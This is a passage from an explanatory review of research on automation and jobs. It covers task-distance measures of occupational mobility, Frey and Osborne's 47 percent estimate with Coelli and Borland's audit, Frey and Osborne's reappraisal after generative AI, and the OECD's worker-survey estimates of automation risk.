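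The formula also leaves out the level at which people do a task. Physicians and nurses are only 0.003 apart on the three broad task groups, because both combine manual, analytical and interactive work in nearly the same proportions. This distance does not reflect the years of medical school a nurse would need to become a physician.

### Task tenure

Task tenure converts these distances into years of experience. Each past spell counts in proportion to how similar that occupation is to the present one:

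$$\mathrm{TT}_{o} = \sum_{k} \big(1 - d(k,o)\big) \times \text{years in } k.$$

A hypothetical worker spends four years in occupation A and three in B, then moves to C. On entering B, the four years in A count as 3.96 years of task tenure, and after three years there the total is 6.96. On the first day in C, each year in A counts as 0.42 and each year in B as 0.49, so task tenure falls to about 3.1 years. The worker then has seven years of general experience and no tenure in C. The worker still has the skills that C doesn't use, since returning to A would bring task tenure back to almost seven years.

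In the example in their 2008 draft, Gathmann and Schönberg multiply the years by the distances themselves. This is a slip, since they weight the years by similarity in a footnote to the same draft, though the two methods happen to give the same total here. In their estimates, they also divide each distance by the largest one they observed, so that no years carry over in the most distant move.

### Where German workers moved

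The work histories came from a two percent sample of German social security records from 1975 to 2001. Employers had to report the start and end of each job, the occupation and the pay. They faced severe penalties for false reports, so the records are more reliable than household surveys. The sample covers more than 100,000 men who started work in West Germany in or after 1975. It leaves out women, the self-employed, civil servants and farm workers. The men had fewer than six years of experience on average, so the results describe early careers better than late ones.

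Men without vocational training changed occupation most often, at 19 percent a year, compared with 11 percent for university graduates. To find out whether movers chose similar work, Gathmann and Schönberg compared actual moves with a benchmark in which each mover picks a new occupation at random, with probability proportional to its size.

| Distance of move | Actual moves | Random moves |
|---|---|---|
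| 10th percentile | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Median | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Mean | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 90th percentile | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Actual moves were shorter at every point, and the difference is statistically significant but not very large. For a quarter of movers, the distance was about 0.6 or more. The level of these figures is also uncertain, because another table in the draft gives a mean distance between 0.19 and 0.28, depending on education.

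Moves also became shorter with experience in all three education groups, most of all among graduates in their first five years. The draft gives the fall in distance over ten years as 0.16 for graduates and 0.03 for men with an apprenticeship. These figures omit a regression term that slows the decline over time, so the real fall for graduates is smaller. The pattern holds when Gathmann and Schönberg compare each man only with himself at other dates, which rules out the possibility that it arises because less settled men make the long moves and then drop out of the data.

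People might also stay close to their old work because they like it. Gathmann and Schönberg accept that taste could explain the short moves, but argue that it cannot explain the wage pattern. People who move to keep doing tasks they enjoy should be willing to accept less money, which would weaken the link between their old and new wages. Yet the link is strongest for short moves. For graduates, the coefficient relating the new wage to the old one is 0.35 for the shortest moves and close to 0 for the longest.

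The value of past experience follows the same pattern. Each year a graduate had spent in the old occupation raised pay in the new one by 2.3 percent if the two were almost identical. The estimated benefit shrinks as the occupations get further apart and disappears at a distance of about 0.3.

### How much of pay growth depends on tasks

In the published article, Gathmann and Schönberg attribute up to 52 percent of overall wage growth to task-specific human capital. The 2008 draft has lower figures, but it shows how they calculate such a share. Accumulated skill raises a graduate's wage by about 36 percent over the first ten years. After ten years the average graduate has 6.2 years of task tenure, and each adds 2.3 percent to pay. Together they add about 14 percent to pay, which is 40 percent of the total growth. General experience accounts for about 46 percent of the growth and occupation-specific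 skill for only 14 percent. For men with less education, task-specific skill accounts for at least 25 to 35 percent of wage growth in the draft.

These returns are hard to estimate because people choose their moves. A man who takes a job far from his old occupation may have found one that suits him unusually well, so his pay falls less than it would from the loss of skill alone. Gathmann and Schönberg therefore also looked at men who lost their jobs because a plant closed. These men did not choose to leave, although they still chose where to go next.

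They then tried to correct for that remaining choice using local labour market conditions, such as the size of a man's occupation in his area and how similar the other occupations there were. Men with many similar jobs nearby have less reason to move to a very different occupation, whatever their talents. This correction assumes that local conditions affect pay only through the moves people make.

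Their estimates of what a year of task tenure is worth to a graduate vary a great deal with the method:

| Sample | Simple regression | Corrected for choice of occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Men who changed firm | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| Men displaced by a plant closure | 2.3% | 0.9% (not statistically significant) |

The evidence that task-specific skill matters is good, since the return is positive in every version and for every education group. The evidence on how much it matters is much weaker, and a share such as 40 or 52 percent depends on the method.

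### The cost of losing a job

The model is most directly useful for automation forecasts when it estimates how much displaced workers lose. Gathmann and Schönberg calculate the loss for a graduate displaced after ten years in an occupation. His wage falls by 12.3 percent if he finds work among the nearest tenth of moves, and by 30.1 percent if he has to accept one of the furthest tenth. The draft's introduction describes the second loss as "almost three times" the first, but by these figures it is about 2.4 times.

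Most of the difference in pay loss between near and distant moves comes from tasks. A worker who leaves an occupation after ten years loses occupation-specific skill worth about 10 percent of pay, at 1 percent a year, whichever occupation he moves to. The remaining loss is about 2 percent of pay after a near move and 20 percent after a distant one.

Gathmann and Schönberg consider both figures too low, because the figures leave out the possibility that the new occupation suits the worker less well. The figures also leave out earnings lost while searching for work. But lost skill is only one reason displaced workers earn less. Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold (2023) summarise earlier studies in which displaced workers' earnings and wages were still 10 to 15 percent lower after fifteen years than they would otherwise have been. Possible causes include poorly matched skills and the loss of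 a job at a firm that paid well. A bank teller who moves to a worse-paying employer can earn less even if the tasks stay the same.

### Barriers that have nothing to do with tasks

Research on American workers supports the idea that skill is tied to tasks. Gathmann and Schönberg cite a 2008 study by Poletaev and Robinson, which used the Dictionary of Occupational Titles and also found that specific skills are partly portable. Yamaguchi (2012), in *Tasks and Heterogeneous Human Capital*, used the same source to model occupations as bundles of tasks. However, Cortes and Gallipoli (2018), in *The Costs of Occupational Mobility*, conclude that for most pairs of occupations, tasks account for no more than 15 percent of the cost of moving between them.

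They reached this figure without using the wage losses of displaced workers. Economists who study trade use gravity equations, in which the flow of goods between two countries depends on how attractive each market is and how far apart they are. Cortes and Gallipoli applied the same idea to people who change occupation. In simplified form their equation is

$$\ln\frac{F_{kj}}{F_{kk}} = D_j - S_k - b\,d_{kj} - g_{kj} + u_{kj},$$

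where $F_{kj}$ is the number of workers who move from occupation $k$ to occupation $j$, and $F_{kk}$ is the number who stay in $k$. The term $d_{kj}$ is the task distance, and $g_{kj}$ is an extra cost of crossing between broad groups, such as from routine manual to non-routine cognitive work. $S_k$ measures how attractive an occupation is, judged by how few people leave it. $D_j$ measures how readily people enter one. An occupation that few people leave and few people enter must be hard to get into, so the difference between $S_j$ and $D_j$ gives the cost of entry.

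In a 2014 draft of the article, Cortes and Gallipoli followed workers month to month in the US Current Population Survey between 1994 and 2012 and grouped their jobs into 37 occupations. They used Gathmann and Schönberg's cosine formula but halved the result, because their task scores can be negative and the distance would otherwise run from 0 to 2. Raising the distance by one standard deviation increased the cost of switching by nearly 20 percent. Moving to a different broad group added 14 to 58 percent.

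Entry costs were far larger than task-related costs. A teacher who becomes a manager moves between occupations with similar tasks, so the difference in tasks reduces the value of the move by only 2 percent. Without any of the costs in the model, however, the move would be worth almost three times as much. For the median occupation, removing all task-related costs would raise the share of workers who leave each month by 7.4 percentage points, about 13 percent of the increase if entry costs also fell to the lowest level in the data.

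Entry costs were highest for attractive occupations, such as law and health care, and low for clerical work, which people readily leave. In the Vancouver School of Economics' *Giovanni Gallipoli on the Costs of Occupational Mobility*, Gallipoli attributes these costs partly to licensing, union rules, vocational training requirements and a lack of information about other jobs. He and Cortes found that licensing, unionisation and training requirements all rise with their estimates of entry costs.

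These estimates depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that every worker receives an offer from every occupation each month, so a shortage of vacancies looks like a high cost of entry. The size of all the costs also depends on an estimate of how much a worker's prospects vary between occupations, which Cortes and Gallipoli derive from the spread of wages among people in their late twenties. A different estimate changes the level of the costs, but has much less effect on the part due to tasks.

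The 15 percent does not contradict Gathmann and Schönberg's wage losses, because they measured the pay of people who had entered a new occupation. Cortes and Gallipoli measured what keeps people from entering one, counting everything workers care about, not just money. Insurance sales might require skills similar to a displaced bank teller's and pay nearly as well, but the teller still could not start without a licence.

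### When technology changes the distances

A table of task distances is accurate only for the date of the task data. Gathmann and Schönberg recalculated theirs with each wave of the survey, and the correlation between waves was about 0.7. In *Digitalization, Change in Skill Distance Between Occupations and Occupational Mobility*, Dupuy, Raux and Signorelli (2026) used the skills requested in American online job advertisements to measure how distances changed between 2011 and 2019, and compared the changes with moves between 385 occupations in French payroll records. They used American advertisements because French workers' moves are unlikely to have influenced them.

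About 80 percent of occupations became more similar to information technology jobs over the period. But about half of all pairs of occupations converged in their use of digital skills and the other half diverged, because some occupations adopted those skills much faster than others. Workers moved more often between occupations that had converged and less often between those that had diverged.

The growing distances made it harder to leave clerical and blue-collar occupations, just as demand for routine clerical work was falling. Dupuy and colleagues estimate that the growing distances affected moves about as much as the changes in demand did. In the short run, they kept some workers from moving into worse-paid jobs, but over a longer period they could leave those workers at greater risk of unemployment. Highly skilled workers benefited, making fewer moves to lower-paying jobs and more to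 better-paying ones.

Dupuy and colleagues' measure of digital distance is crude, because it compares only how far each occupation is from information technology work. The digital distance between two occupations that are equally far from it, as nursing and carpentry might be, would be zero. To allow for this, they also control for the overall difference in skills, and the effect of digital distance remains.

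### Putting the distance next to an automation forecast

Task distance contains no information about machines. It therefore cannot test a forecast of which occupations will be automated, but it can test what people infer from the forecast about workers, such as whether displaced workers will find similar work elsewhere.

A forecaster could take occupations with high automation scores and look for nearby ones with low scores. The number of openings in those occupations shows how many people could move, and Gathmann and Schönberg's returns give a rough idea of the pay they would lose. Entry requirements have to come from another source, as the case of physicians and nurses shows. Simulations of displaced workers' moves do this kind of calculation for whole economies.

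Occupations close to a threatened one may be threatened too, because a machine that can do a task in one occupation can usually do it in others. If machines take over serving customers in occupations A, B and C, the remaining work is (0, 0.4, 0.2) in B and (0, 0.5, 0.9) in C. A worker with ten years in A still has the skills of the old job, including serving customers, so the table compares that old job with the new versions of B and C. It applies the returns for displaced graduates, which are 1 percent a year for occupation-specific skill and 2.3 percent for task-specific skill.

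| Move | Distance before automation | Loss of pay | Distance after automation | Loss of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.01 | 10% | 0.63 | 25% |
| A to C | 0.58 | 23% | 0.67 | 25% |

Before automation, moving from A to B is easy. Afterwards it is almost as hard as moving to C, because the skill that A and B shared is no longer useful. A forecaster who instead compared A and C after automation would get a distance of only 0.11 and conclude that the move had become easy. That figure leaves out the years the worker spent learning to serve customers. Dupuy and colleagues guard against this error in one of their checks by comparing the old skills of the occupation a worker leaves with the new skills of the one the worker enters.

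Estimates from plant closures also probably understate workers' losses from large-scale automation. When one plant closes, its workers can often find work in the same occupation at another firm, and few others are looking for jobs at the same time. If machines take over an occupation everywhere, all its workers turn to the same few neighbouring occupations, which sets off the ripple effects that Acemoglu and colleagues describe.

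Work histories also don't show when workers' tasks change within the same occupation. Gathmann later studied such changes with Grimm and Winkler (2024).

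## Expert judgement: how Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

A forecast of automation needs a judgement about what machines can do, and task distances do not provide one. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Osborne, both at Oxford, made that judgement with a group of machine-learning researchers.

Frey and Osborne started from the 2003 model of Autor, Levy and Murnane, in which computers replace labour in routine tasks. They kept its equation but moved the boundary between the labour that computers can replace and the labour they can't. In their version, computers can take over any task for which enough data can be collected, unless an engineering problem remains unsolved. Driving in traffic had been a standard example of a non-routine task, but in 2010 Google announced that it had several self-driving cars. Frey and Osborne therefore counted truck driving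 and legal writing, but not persuasion, among the tasks that computers would soon do.

### Labels for 70 occupations

The labels for the 70 occupations drew on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. Participants considered whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do a job's tasks, given enough data. They allowed for the possibility that an employer might simplify a task to suit a machine. An occupation received a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and otherwise a 0. The 70 were the occupations whose labels they were most confident in.

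Frey and Osborne labelled 37 of 70 occupations automatable, including cashiers, dishwashers, taxi drivers, loan officers and paralegals. The other 33 included surgeons, clergy, plumbers, hairdressers, waiters and economists.

Frey and Osborne combined judgement with data because relying on either alone had caused problems in earlier research on which jobs could move abroad. One economist had read the O\*NET descriptions and scored each occupation by hand, a method other researchers could not easily replicate. Rankings calculated directly from O\*NET ratings had put lawyers and judges among the easiest jobs to move and data entry clerks among the hardest.

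### Three bottlenecks and nine ratings

Frey and Osborne named three "engineering bottlenecks", problems they expected to hold back automation for a decade or two. They chose nine O\*NET ratings to measure how much each occupation's work involves these problems.

| Bottleneck | What machines did badly in 2013 | O\*NET ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Recognising and handling irregular objects in cluttered places, and recovering from a mistake such as dropping one | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; work in cramped spaces and awkward positions |
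| Creative intelligence | Producing new ideas that people find valuable | Originality; knowledge of the fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Recognising emotions as they occur and responding sensibly | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

Frey and Osborne thought creativity was hard to automate because nobody could state what people value clearly enough to put it into a program, and people disagree about what is valuable. They did not see novelty as the obstacle, since a drawing program called AARON had already produced thousands of pictures.

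Engineers can sometimes avoid a bottleneck by changing the surroundings, as they did with the assembly line. Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots, stuck bar codes on the floor so that its robots could tell where they were. Prefabrication similarly moves part of construction work from an irregular site into a factory.

For eight of the nine ratings, Frey and Osborne used O\*NET's "level" scale, which describes how much of an ability a job requires. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is a low level, packing oranges quickly a medium one and open-heart surgery a high one. The ninth rating, cramped work space, records how often workers face such conditions. The level scale reflects what is hard for people, so a task near the bottom, such as changing a light bulb in an unfamiliar house, can still be hard for a robot.

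### From 70 labels to 702 scores

The nine ratings place each occupation at a point in a nine-dimensional space, where occupations that need similar abilities lie close together. The classifier estimates a hidden score $f$ for each point and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}.$$

A hidden score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of 4 gives 0.98.

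An ordinary logistic regression would assume that $f$ is a weighted sum of the nine ratings. A Gaussian process does not fix the shape of the relationship in advance. It assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar hidden scores, and that this resemblance fades with distance. In the version that Frey and Osborne chose, the assumed correlation between the hidden scores of two occupations is

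$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are their lists of ratings and $\ell$ sets how quickly the resemblance fades. Each labelled occupation therefore raises or lowers the scores of those around it, and affects the nearest ones most. Far from all 70, the probability returns to 0.5. A score near one half can thus mean that the nearby labels conflict or that there are no nearby labels at all.

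Cashiers, file clerks and credit clerks were among the 70 hand-labelled occupations, and all three were labelled automatable. Bank tellers were not among the 70, and the model gave them a 0.98 probability of automation. Paralegals scored 0.94 and lawyers 0.035.

Frey and Osborne tested each classifier by fitting it to half of the labelled occupations and checking its predictions against the labels of the other half. They repeated this for 100 random splits. They measured accuracy as the chance that an occupation labelled automatable gets a higher score than one labelled not automatable, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The Gaussian process reached 0.894 and the logistic regression 0.827.

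This test shows that the labels follow a consistent pattern in the nine ratings, but not that they are right. Frey and Osborne accepted that nobody can check a label until a machine has taken over the job. If the researchers overestimated what software could do in offices, the classifier would repeat the error for similar office jobs and still do well on the test.

Because the labels might be wrong, Frey and Osborne let the classifier override them. With 0.5 as the dividing line, the final score contradicted the label in six of the 70 occupations. Surveyors were labelled automatable but scored 0.38, and waiters were labelled not automatable but scored 0.94, the same as accountants. Osborne and Frey (2018) replied to critics in *Automation and the future of work*, where they counted the waiters as a success for the classifier because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, had since opened.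 Eatsa showed that some restaurants can do without waiters, but not that machines can do everything waiters do in other restaurants.

Finally, Frey and Osborne called a score of 0.7 or more high risk and a score below 0.3 low risk. The 702 occupations covered about 138 million American jobs in 2010. High-risk occupations held 47 percent of them, or about 65 million, medium-risk occupations 19 percent and low-risk occupations 33 percent. The jobs in an occupation count towards the 47 percent either all together or not at all. Drivers of light trucks and delivery vans are left out because their occupation scored 0.69, although the researchers had labelled their work fully automatable.

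### A capability estimate with a rough timeline

Frey and Osborne wrote that jobs in the high-risk group were potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They said they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs machines would take. That would also depend on wages, equipment prices, regulation, public resistance, and technical progress that nobody can predict reliably. They also left out the possibility that workers would spend the time a machine frees on other tasks in the same job. In task-model terms, they estimated the possible reach of the displacement effect and left out the productivity and reinstatement effects.

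Frey and Osborne also wrote that the probabilities "can be seen as a rough timeline", and that computers would probably replace workers in high-scoring occupations relatively soon. They described two waves of automation. The first would replace most workers in transport and logistics, most office support staff and many production workers. Automation would then slow while engineers worked on perception and manipulation. The second wave would come once engineers overcame the creative and social bottlenecks.

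These passages do forecast what will happen to workers, or at least the order in which it will happen. The method does not support these forecasts, because neither the labels nor the ratings contain dates. The researchers judged whether equipment available in 2013 could do a job. The classifier therefore gives a job scored 0.98 a higher probability of being automatable with that equipment than a job scored 0.75, but this does not mean the first job will be automated sooner. The timescale of a decade or two is Frey and Osborne's own guess.

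In *Oops* (2022), the American technology think tank ITIF described the 47 percent as an estimate of the share of jobs that technology would probably eliminate within 20 years, and declared the estimate wrong after nine years.

Osborne and Frey had already rejected that reading in their 2018 reply: "Our study wasn't even a prediction." They compared the figure with American farming, which employed over 40 percent of the workforce in 1900 and now employs less than 2 percent. They argued that someone assessing the potential for automation in 1900 would probably have arrived at a similar number. The comparison makes 47 percent look less extraordinary, but farming took most of a century to shrink that far. Without a time limit, almost no employment data could contradict the estimate.

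### Coelli and Borland's audit

The most detailed examination of the method is *Behind the headline number* (2019), by Coelli and Borland, two economists at the University of Melbourne. They accepted that Frey and Osborne were estimating potential job losses from technology alone, and asked whether the method was a good way to estimate them.

The main objection concerns how Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations. They did not explain how they combined the opinions of different researchers, and some labels are hard to reconcile with the task lists. Accountants and auditors, for example, were labelled fully automatable, although their tasks include interviewing staff, advising managers on financial controls and designing accounting systems.

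The assumption that data would be available may have contributed to this. Thirteen of the 37 automatable occupations consist mainly of non-routine cognitive work, and twelve of those have average or above-average O\*NET ratings for getting information. An accountant spends part of the day collecting the data that was assumed to be available.

Coelli and Borland also suspect that technologists tend to overestimate their own field. They support this with studies of other professionals, such as surgeons, but have no direct evidence about the Oxford group.

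Frey and Osborne's appendix sorts the 70 occupations into routine and non-routine ones. The researchers labelled as automatable 19 of the 20 routine occupations and 18 of the 50 non-routine ones. The labels therefore mostly match the 2003 distinction between routine and non-routine work, and they are most open to dispute where they depart from it, in jobs like accounting. This overlap helps explain why Coelli and Borland later found that the scores added little to predictions of employment based on the routine categories.

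#### Scores that rise with dexterity

Jobs that need more perception and manipulation should have lower automation scores if these hold back automation, but Coelli and Borland found the opposite. An occupation with a score of 1 has, on average, a manual dexterity rating about 1.1 points higher than one with a score of 0, a large gap given that the average rating among the 70 labelled occupations is only 1.8. Finger dexterity and cramped work also rise with the score. Frey and Osborne's own averages, on a different scale, show the same pattern, with manual dexterity at 22 in the low-risk group, 34 in the medium-risk group and 36 in the high-risk group.

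Coelli and Borland blame the labels, because simpler models fitted to the same 70 occupations did not produce the expected negative relationship either. But one of their results partly supports the method. When they held the other ratings constant, occupations that required more manual dexterity or more cramped work were less likely to be labelled automatable. Many manual jobs need little originality or persuasion, which raises their automation scores and hides the effect of dexterity in a simple comparison. Finger dexterity and negotiation still had the wrong sign, though estimates for nine related variables from 70 cases are not very reliable.

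They raise a deeper problem in a footnote. A true bottleneck should prevent full automation however easy the rest of the job is, and it is unclear whether the classifier can represent such a rule. Roofers score 0.90 and stonemasons 0.89, although both work with their hands on the irregular sites that Frey and Osborne considered difficult for robots. Frey and Osborne point to prefabrication, but it would have to replace most on-site work to justify scores this high.

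#### Two peaks

The scores cluster at the extremes, with about half of the 702 occupations either below 0.1 or at 0.9 and above. Frey and Osborne interpreted the gap in the middle as the plateau between their two waves. Coelli and Borland think the gap is much more likely an artefact of fitting a logistic model to labels split almost evenly between 1 and 0.

A year before this audit, Osborne and Frey had defended the two peaks as a sign of the model's confidence, which its success on the held-out labels supported. Both explanations can be right, since the classifier may be justifiably confident about which label the researchers would have given even if the peaks contain no information about waves of automation. The researchers also left out the occupations they found doubtful, which probably sharpened the peaks.

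#### The cut-off

The 47 percent also depends on the 0.7 cut-off for high risk, which has no special justification. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of jobs at high risk using other cut-offs, and did the same with two models of their own fitted to the same labels.

| Cut-off | Frey and Osborne's scores | Simple logistic model | Logistic model with curves and interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
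| 0.5 | 64% | 58% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 56% | 56% |
| 0.7 | 48% | 54% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 43% | 49% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 38% | 51% |
| 0.95 | 17% | 31% | 47% |

Their figure at 0.7 is 48 percent rather than 47, probably because they counted employees and left out the self-employed. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 halves the share at risk without any change in the judgement about what machines can do. Both alternative models give a higher share than Frey and Osborne's at 0.7, so the Gaussian process did not inflate the headline figure. This agreement is weak evidence that the share is right, because all three models were trained on the same 70 labels.

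### The reappraisal after generative AI

Ten years after their original study, Frey and Osborne asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* whether systems such as GPT-4 had removed the three bottlenecks.

Frey and Osborne changed their minds most about social intelligence. They concluded that AI could now replace people in many remote interactions, and they expected telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators to disappear. In 2013 they had put travel agents' probability of automation at only 0.099. They still thought that work done in person was safe, because language models have no bodies and customers trust people they have met. They also expected companies to keep AI away from valuable long-term customers, because its output sometimes includes made-up facts.

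Frey and Osborne conceded only that AI might do creative work that recombines existing ideas. In their example, AI might write another Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*. AI does best when the goal can be defined, such as the score in a video game, and nobody can define in advance what a new kind of art should achieve.

Frey and Osborne barely changed their view of perception and manipulation. Driverless vehicles worked in harbours, mines and warehouses, where engineers control the surroundings. On public roads, there are too many rare events for the training data to cover, and a fatal mistake cannot be undone.

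In their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne also offer an answer to objections like the one about accountants, although they do not mention Coelli and Borland. They argue that counting the tasks a machine can do is misleading because employers reorganise work. Electric street lights eliminated lamplighters, even though no robot ever learned to climb lampposts. An accounting system that records every transaction might similarly remove the need for some interviews. But the argument also weakens their own method, since the researchers had labelled occupations by reading O\*NET's lists of existing tasks.

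Frey and Osborne (2023) wrote in a shorter article, *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, that generative AI was not yet an automation technology because it needed a person to prompt it and to select, check and edit its output. They expected it to affect pay before it affected the number of jobs, as Uber had. Satellite navigation let drivers who did not know a city compete with those who did, and research by Frey and colleagues found that drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent when Uber arrived. Autor and Thompson describe the same mechanism in occupations that lose their expert tasks.

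Frey and Osborne also thought that language models might already be close to their limits, because developers had used much of the available text, training was expensive and chips would improve more slowly. They expected the bottlenecks of 2013 to last for the foreseeable future unless there were major breakthroughs.

### The bottlenecks in 2026

The expectation that language models were near their limits was wrong. By late 2026, AI systems work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a need for constant prompting and editing no longer distinguishes them from automation. Frey and Osborne did not define a major breakthrough, and whether this refutes the forecast about the bottlenecks depends on what counts as one.

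Creative intelligence is the barrier to automation that has weakened most. In 2013 mathematicians scored 0.047 and application software developers 0.042 because their work requires originality. AI has since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. These results contradict the view that language models only recombine existing ideas at an average standard. They fit the argument about goals better, because a computer can check a proof and a programmer can test a program. Work with no such test, such as founding a new artistic style, remains the stronger case for a creative bottleneck.

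Frey and Osborne's 2013 evidence that social intelligence is hard to automate is obsolete. They relied on the failure of chatbots to pass as human in a yearly competition, and AI now converses fluently in text and speech. The remaining obstacles are physical presence and trust, much as they argued in 2023.

The perception and manipulation bottleneck seems to have held up best. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, which is more than Frey and Osborne expected in the near term. But plumbing or caring for someone at home requires a machine to handle unfamiliar objects in places nobody has prepared for it.

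This nearly reverses the order they proposed in 2013, when truck drivers scored 0.79 and they expected creative and social work to be automated last. They also concluded that well-paid and highly educated occupations were the least susceptible, but much of the work AI has since learned belongs to those occupations.

This does not make a low score false, because the scores refer to full automation. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not whole jobs. A software developer whose tools write all the code may still have to find out what the customer needs. The developer's score of 0.042 could then still be right even if most of the working day changed.

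Frey now stresses that new technology, including AI, does not necessarily raise productivity, and he explained why in an interview with Partridge (2026), *Carl Benedikt Frey*. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about automation that raises productivity only a little, which they call so-so technology.

Each label also applies to everyone in an occupation. Osborne and Frey argued in 2018 that this matters little, since a taxi driver or a cashier does essentially the same work everywhere. They were responding to researchers who had used surveys of individual workers to estimate that 9 or 14 percent of jobs were at high risk.

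## Worker surveys: forecasts recalculated from what individuals do

The economists David Autor and Michael Handel used a representative survey of Americans to test whether workers in the same occupation do the same tasks. They reported in *Putting Tasks to the Test* (2013) that tasks vary substantially within occupations as well as between them, and that these differences help predict who earns more among people in the same occupation.

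Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, used the same survey to question two of Frey and Osborne's scores. Bookkeeping clerks scored 0.98, but only 24 percent of them did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, who scored 0.92, the figure was 4 percent.

These examples illustrate two different objections. Bookkeepers differ from one another, so a single score cannot fit them all. But 96 percent of retail salespeople deal with people, and if that makes their work hard to automate, 0.92 was too high for the whole occupation. A better occupation score would solve this second problem without any data on individuals. Much of the dispute over the 47 percent estimate concerns how much each objection explains the lower estimates that followed.

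### From 702 scores to one for each worker

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, which asks people how often they do particular tasks at work. They converted the answers into shares of working time. A task done less than once a week counted as 1/7, and one done less than once a month as 1/30. They then divided each number by the worker's total. If a daily task counts as 1, someone who sells every day and does two other tasks less than once a week is counted as spending 78 percent of working time selling, whether the selling takes five minutes a day or five hours.

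The researchers next had to match Frey and Osborne's scores to individual workers. The American file identified only broad occupation groups, and one group included both bank tellers, scored at 0.98, and travel agents, scored at 0.099. The researchers therefore made several copies of each worker's record, one for every score the worker might have, and gave the copies equal weight.

They then fitted a model that predicts the score from the worker's answers, and gave more weight to copies whose scores were close to the prediction:

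$$w_{ij} = \frac{f(\hat{y}_i - y_{ij})}{\sum_k f(\hat{y}_i - y_{ik})},$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted score of worker $i$, $y_{ij}$ is the score attached to copy $j$, and $f$ is the standard normal density, which is highest when the two agree. They refitted the model with the new weights and repeated the process until the weights settled.

Applied as written, this formula gives the copies nearly equal weights. Suppose a teller's group contained only tellers and travel agents, and the model predicted 0.6 for this worker. The copy with the teller's score would then get a weight of 0.51, and the copy with the travel agent's score would get 0.49.

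Finally, the model predicted a risk for every worker. Only 9 percent of American workers reached 0.7, Frey and Osborne's threshold for high risk. The two peaks in the distribution of the original scores moved towards the middle, and the average risk was 0.38. The researchers applied the same model to 20 other countries, where the share of workers at high risk ranged from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Austria, Germany and Spain.

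In the model, automation risk falls as workers spend more time presenting, influencing people, training others or programming. It rises with selling, exchanging information and using the fingers or hands. The result for hands matches the oddity in Frey and Osborne's scores, which also rise with dexterity.

Comparisons between countries also give some support to the task argument. Austria's share at high risk is 3.2 percentage points above the American one, and the mix of occupations explains none of the difference. By this measure, Austrians have more automatable jobs than Americans in the same broad occupation groups. Researchers who got 59 percent for Germany by applying the American scores to German employment assumed there were no such differences. Arntz and colleagues also found lower shares at risk in countries that had invested more in information technology, so a low share can mean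 that employers have already automated the easy tasks.

### Schooling and income as predictors

Osborne and Frey objected that this model relies heavily on things other than tasks, including a worker's sex, age, education and income. They wrote that, by its logic, a female taxi driver with a PhD is less likely to lose her job to a self-driving car than a man who has driven for decades.

In the published coefficients, education makes a clear difference to a worker's estimated automation risk, but sex makes hardly any. With the usual logistic conversion, being a woman lowers a risk of 0.50 to about 0.49. A university degree lowers it to 0.38, compared with someone who did not complete upper secondary school. To get the same reduction, a worker would have to spend about 11 percentage points more of the working day influencing people. The average worker spends only 3 percent of their time on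 this.

Education may stand in for differences in tasks that the survey misses, since an employer probably gives the harder accounts to the better-qualified bookkeeper. But the model then can't show which tasks lower that bookkeeper's risk. One of the paper's main findings is that 44 percent of Americans with only lower secondary education were at high risk, against 1 percent or less of university graduates. That finding is partly circular because education was one of the model's inputs.

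### The OECD's 14 percent

Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini (2018) made a second estimate for the OECD that stayed closer to the Oxford method. They used the 70 hand-labelled occupations instead of the 702 scores and left out sex, education and income.

Nedelkoska and Quintini used the Canadian part of PIAAC because they needed detailed occupation codes to match the labels to workers (Quintini 2019, *Automation, Skills Use and Training*). It distinguishes 440 occupations, so tellers and travel agents no longer share a code. Every Canadian in a labelled occupation received its label. Nedelkoska and Quintini then estimated how the labels related to the workers' answers about tasks that correspond to Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks, and used the result to predict the automation risk of each worker in 32 countries.

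On average, 14 percent of jobs had an automation risk of 0.7 or more, and another 32 percent had a risk between 0.5 and 0.7. The median job had a risk of 0.48. The share at 0.7 or more ranged from 6 percent in Norway to 33 percent in Slovakia, and Hyee's *Technological change and the labour market* gives 10 percent for the United States. A cut-off of 0.5 would have put 46 percent of jobs at high risk, so the headline figure depends on the threshold at least as much as Frey and Osborne's does.

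Temizel (2020), in *Who is at risk of automation?*, compared several countries' data for fitting the model, then reran the approach for 33 countries and again found 14 percent overall and 10 percent for the United States. Konstantinos Pouliakas (2018) used a survey of workers in the European Union instead and also found 14 percent. This agreement shows that the result does not depend on one data set, but it is weak evidence that the figure is right, because all of these estimates rest on the same 70 labels.

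Osborne and Frey argued that their model was better than the OECD's simpler one because it predicted held-out labels more accurately. The comparison is not quite fair, because everyone in an occupation has the same label. If tasks vary within occupations, a correct model of individuals would lose some accuracy on this test, since its scores would differ from the label for people who do untypical work.

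### A German estimate without the Oxford labels

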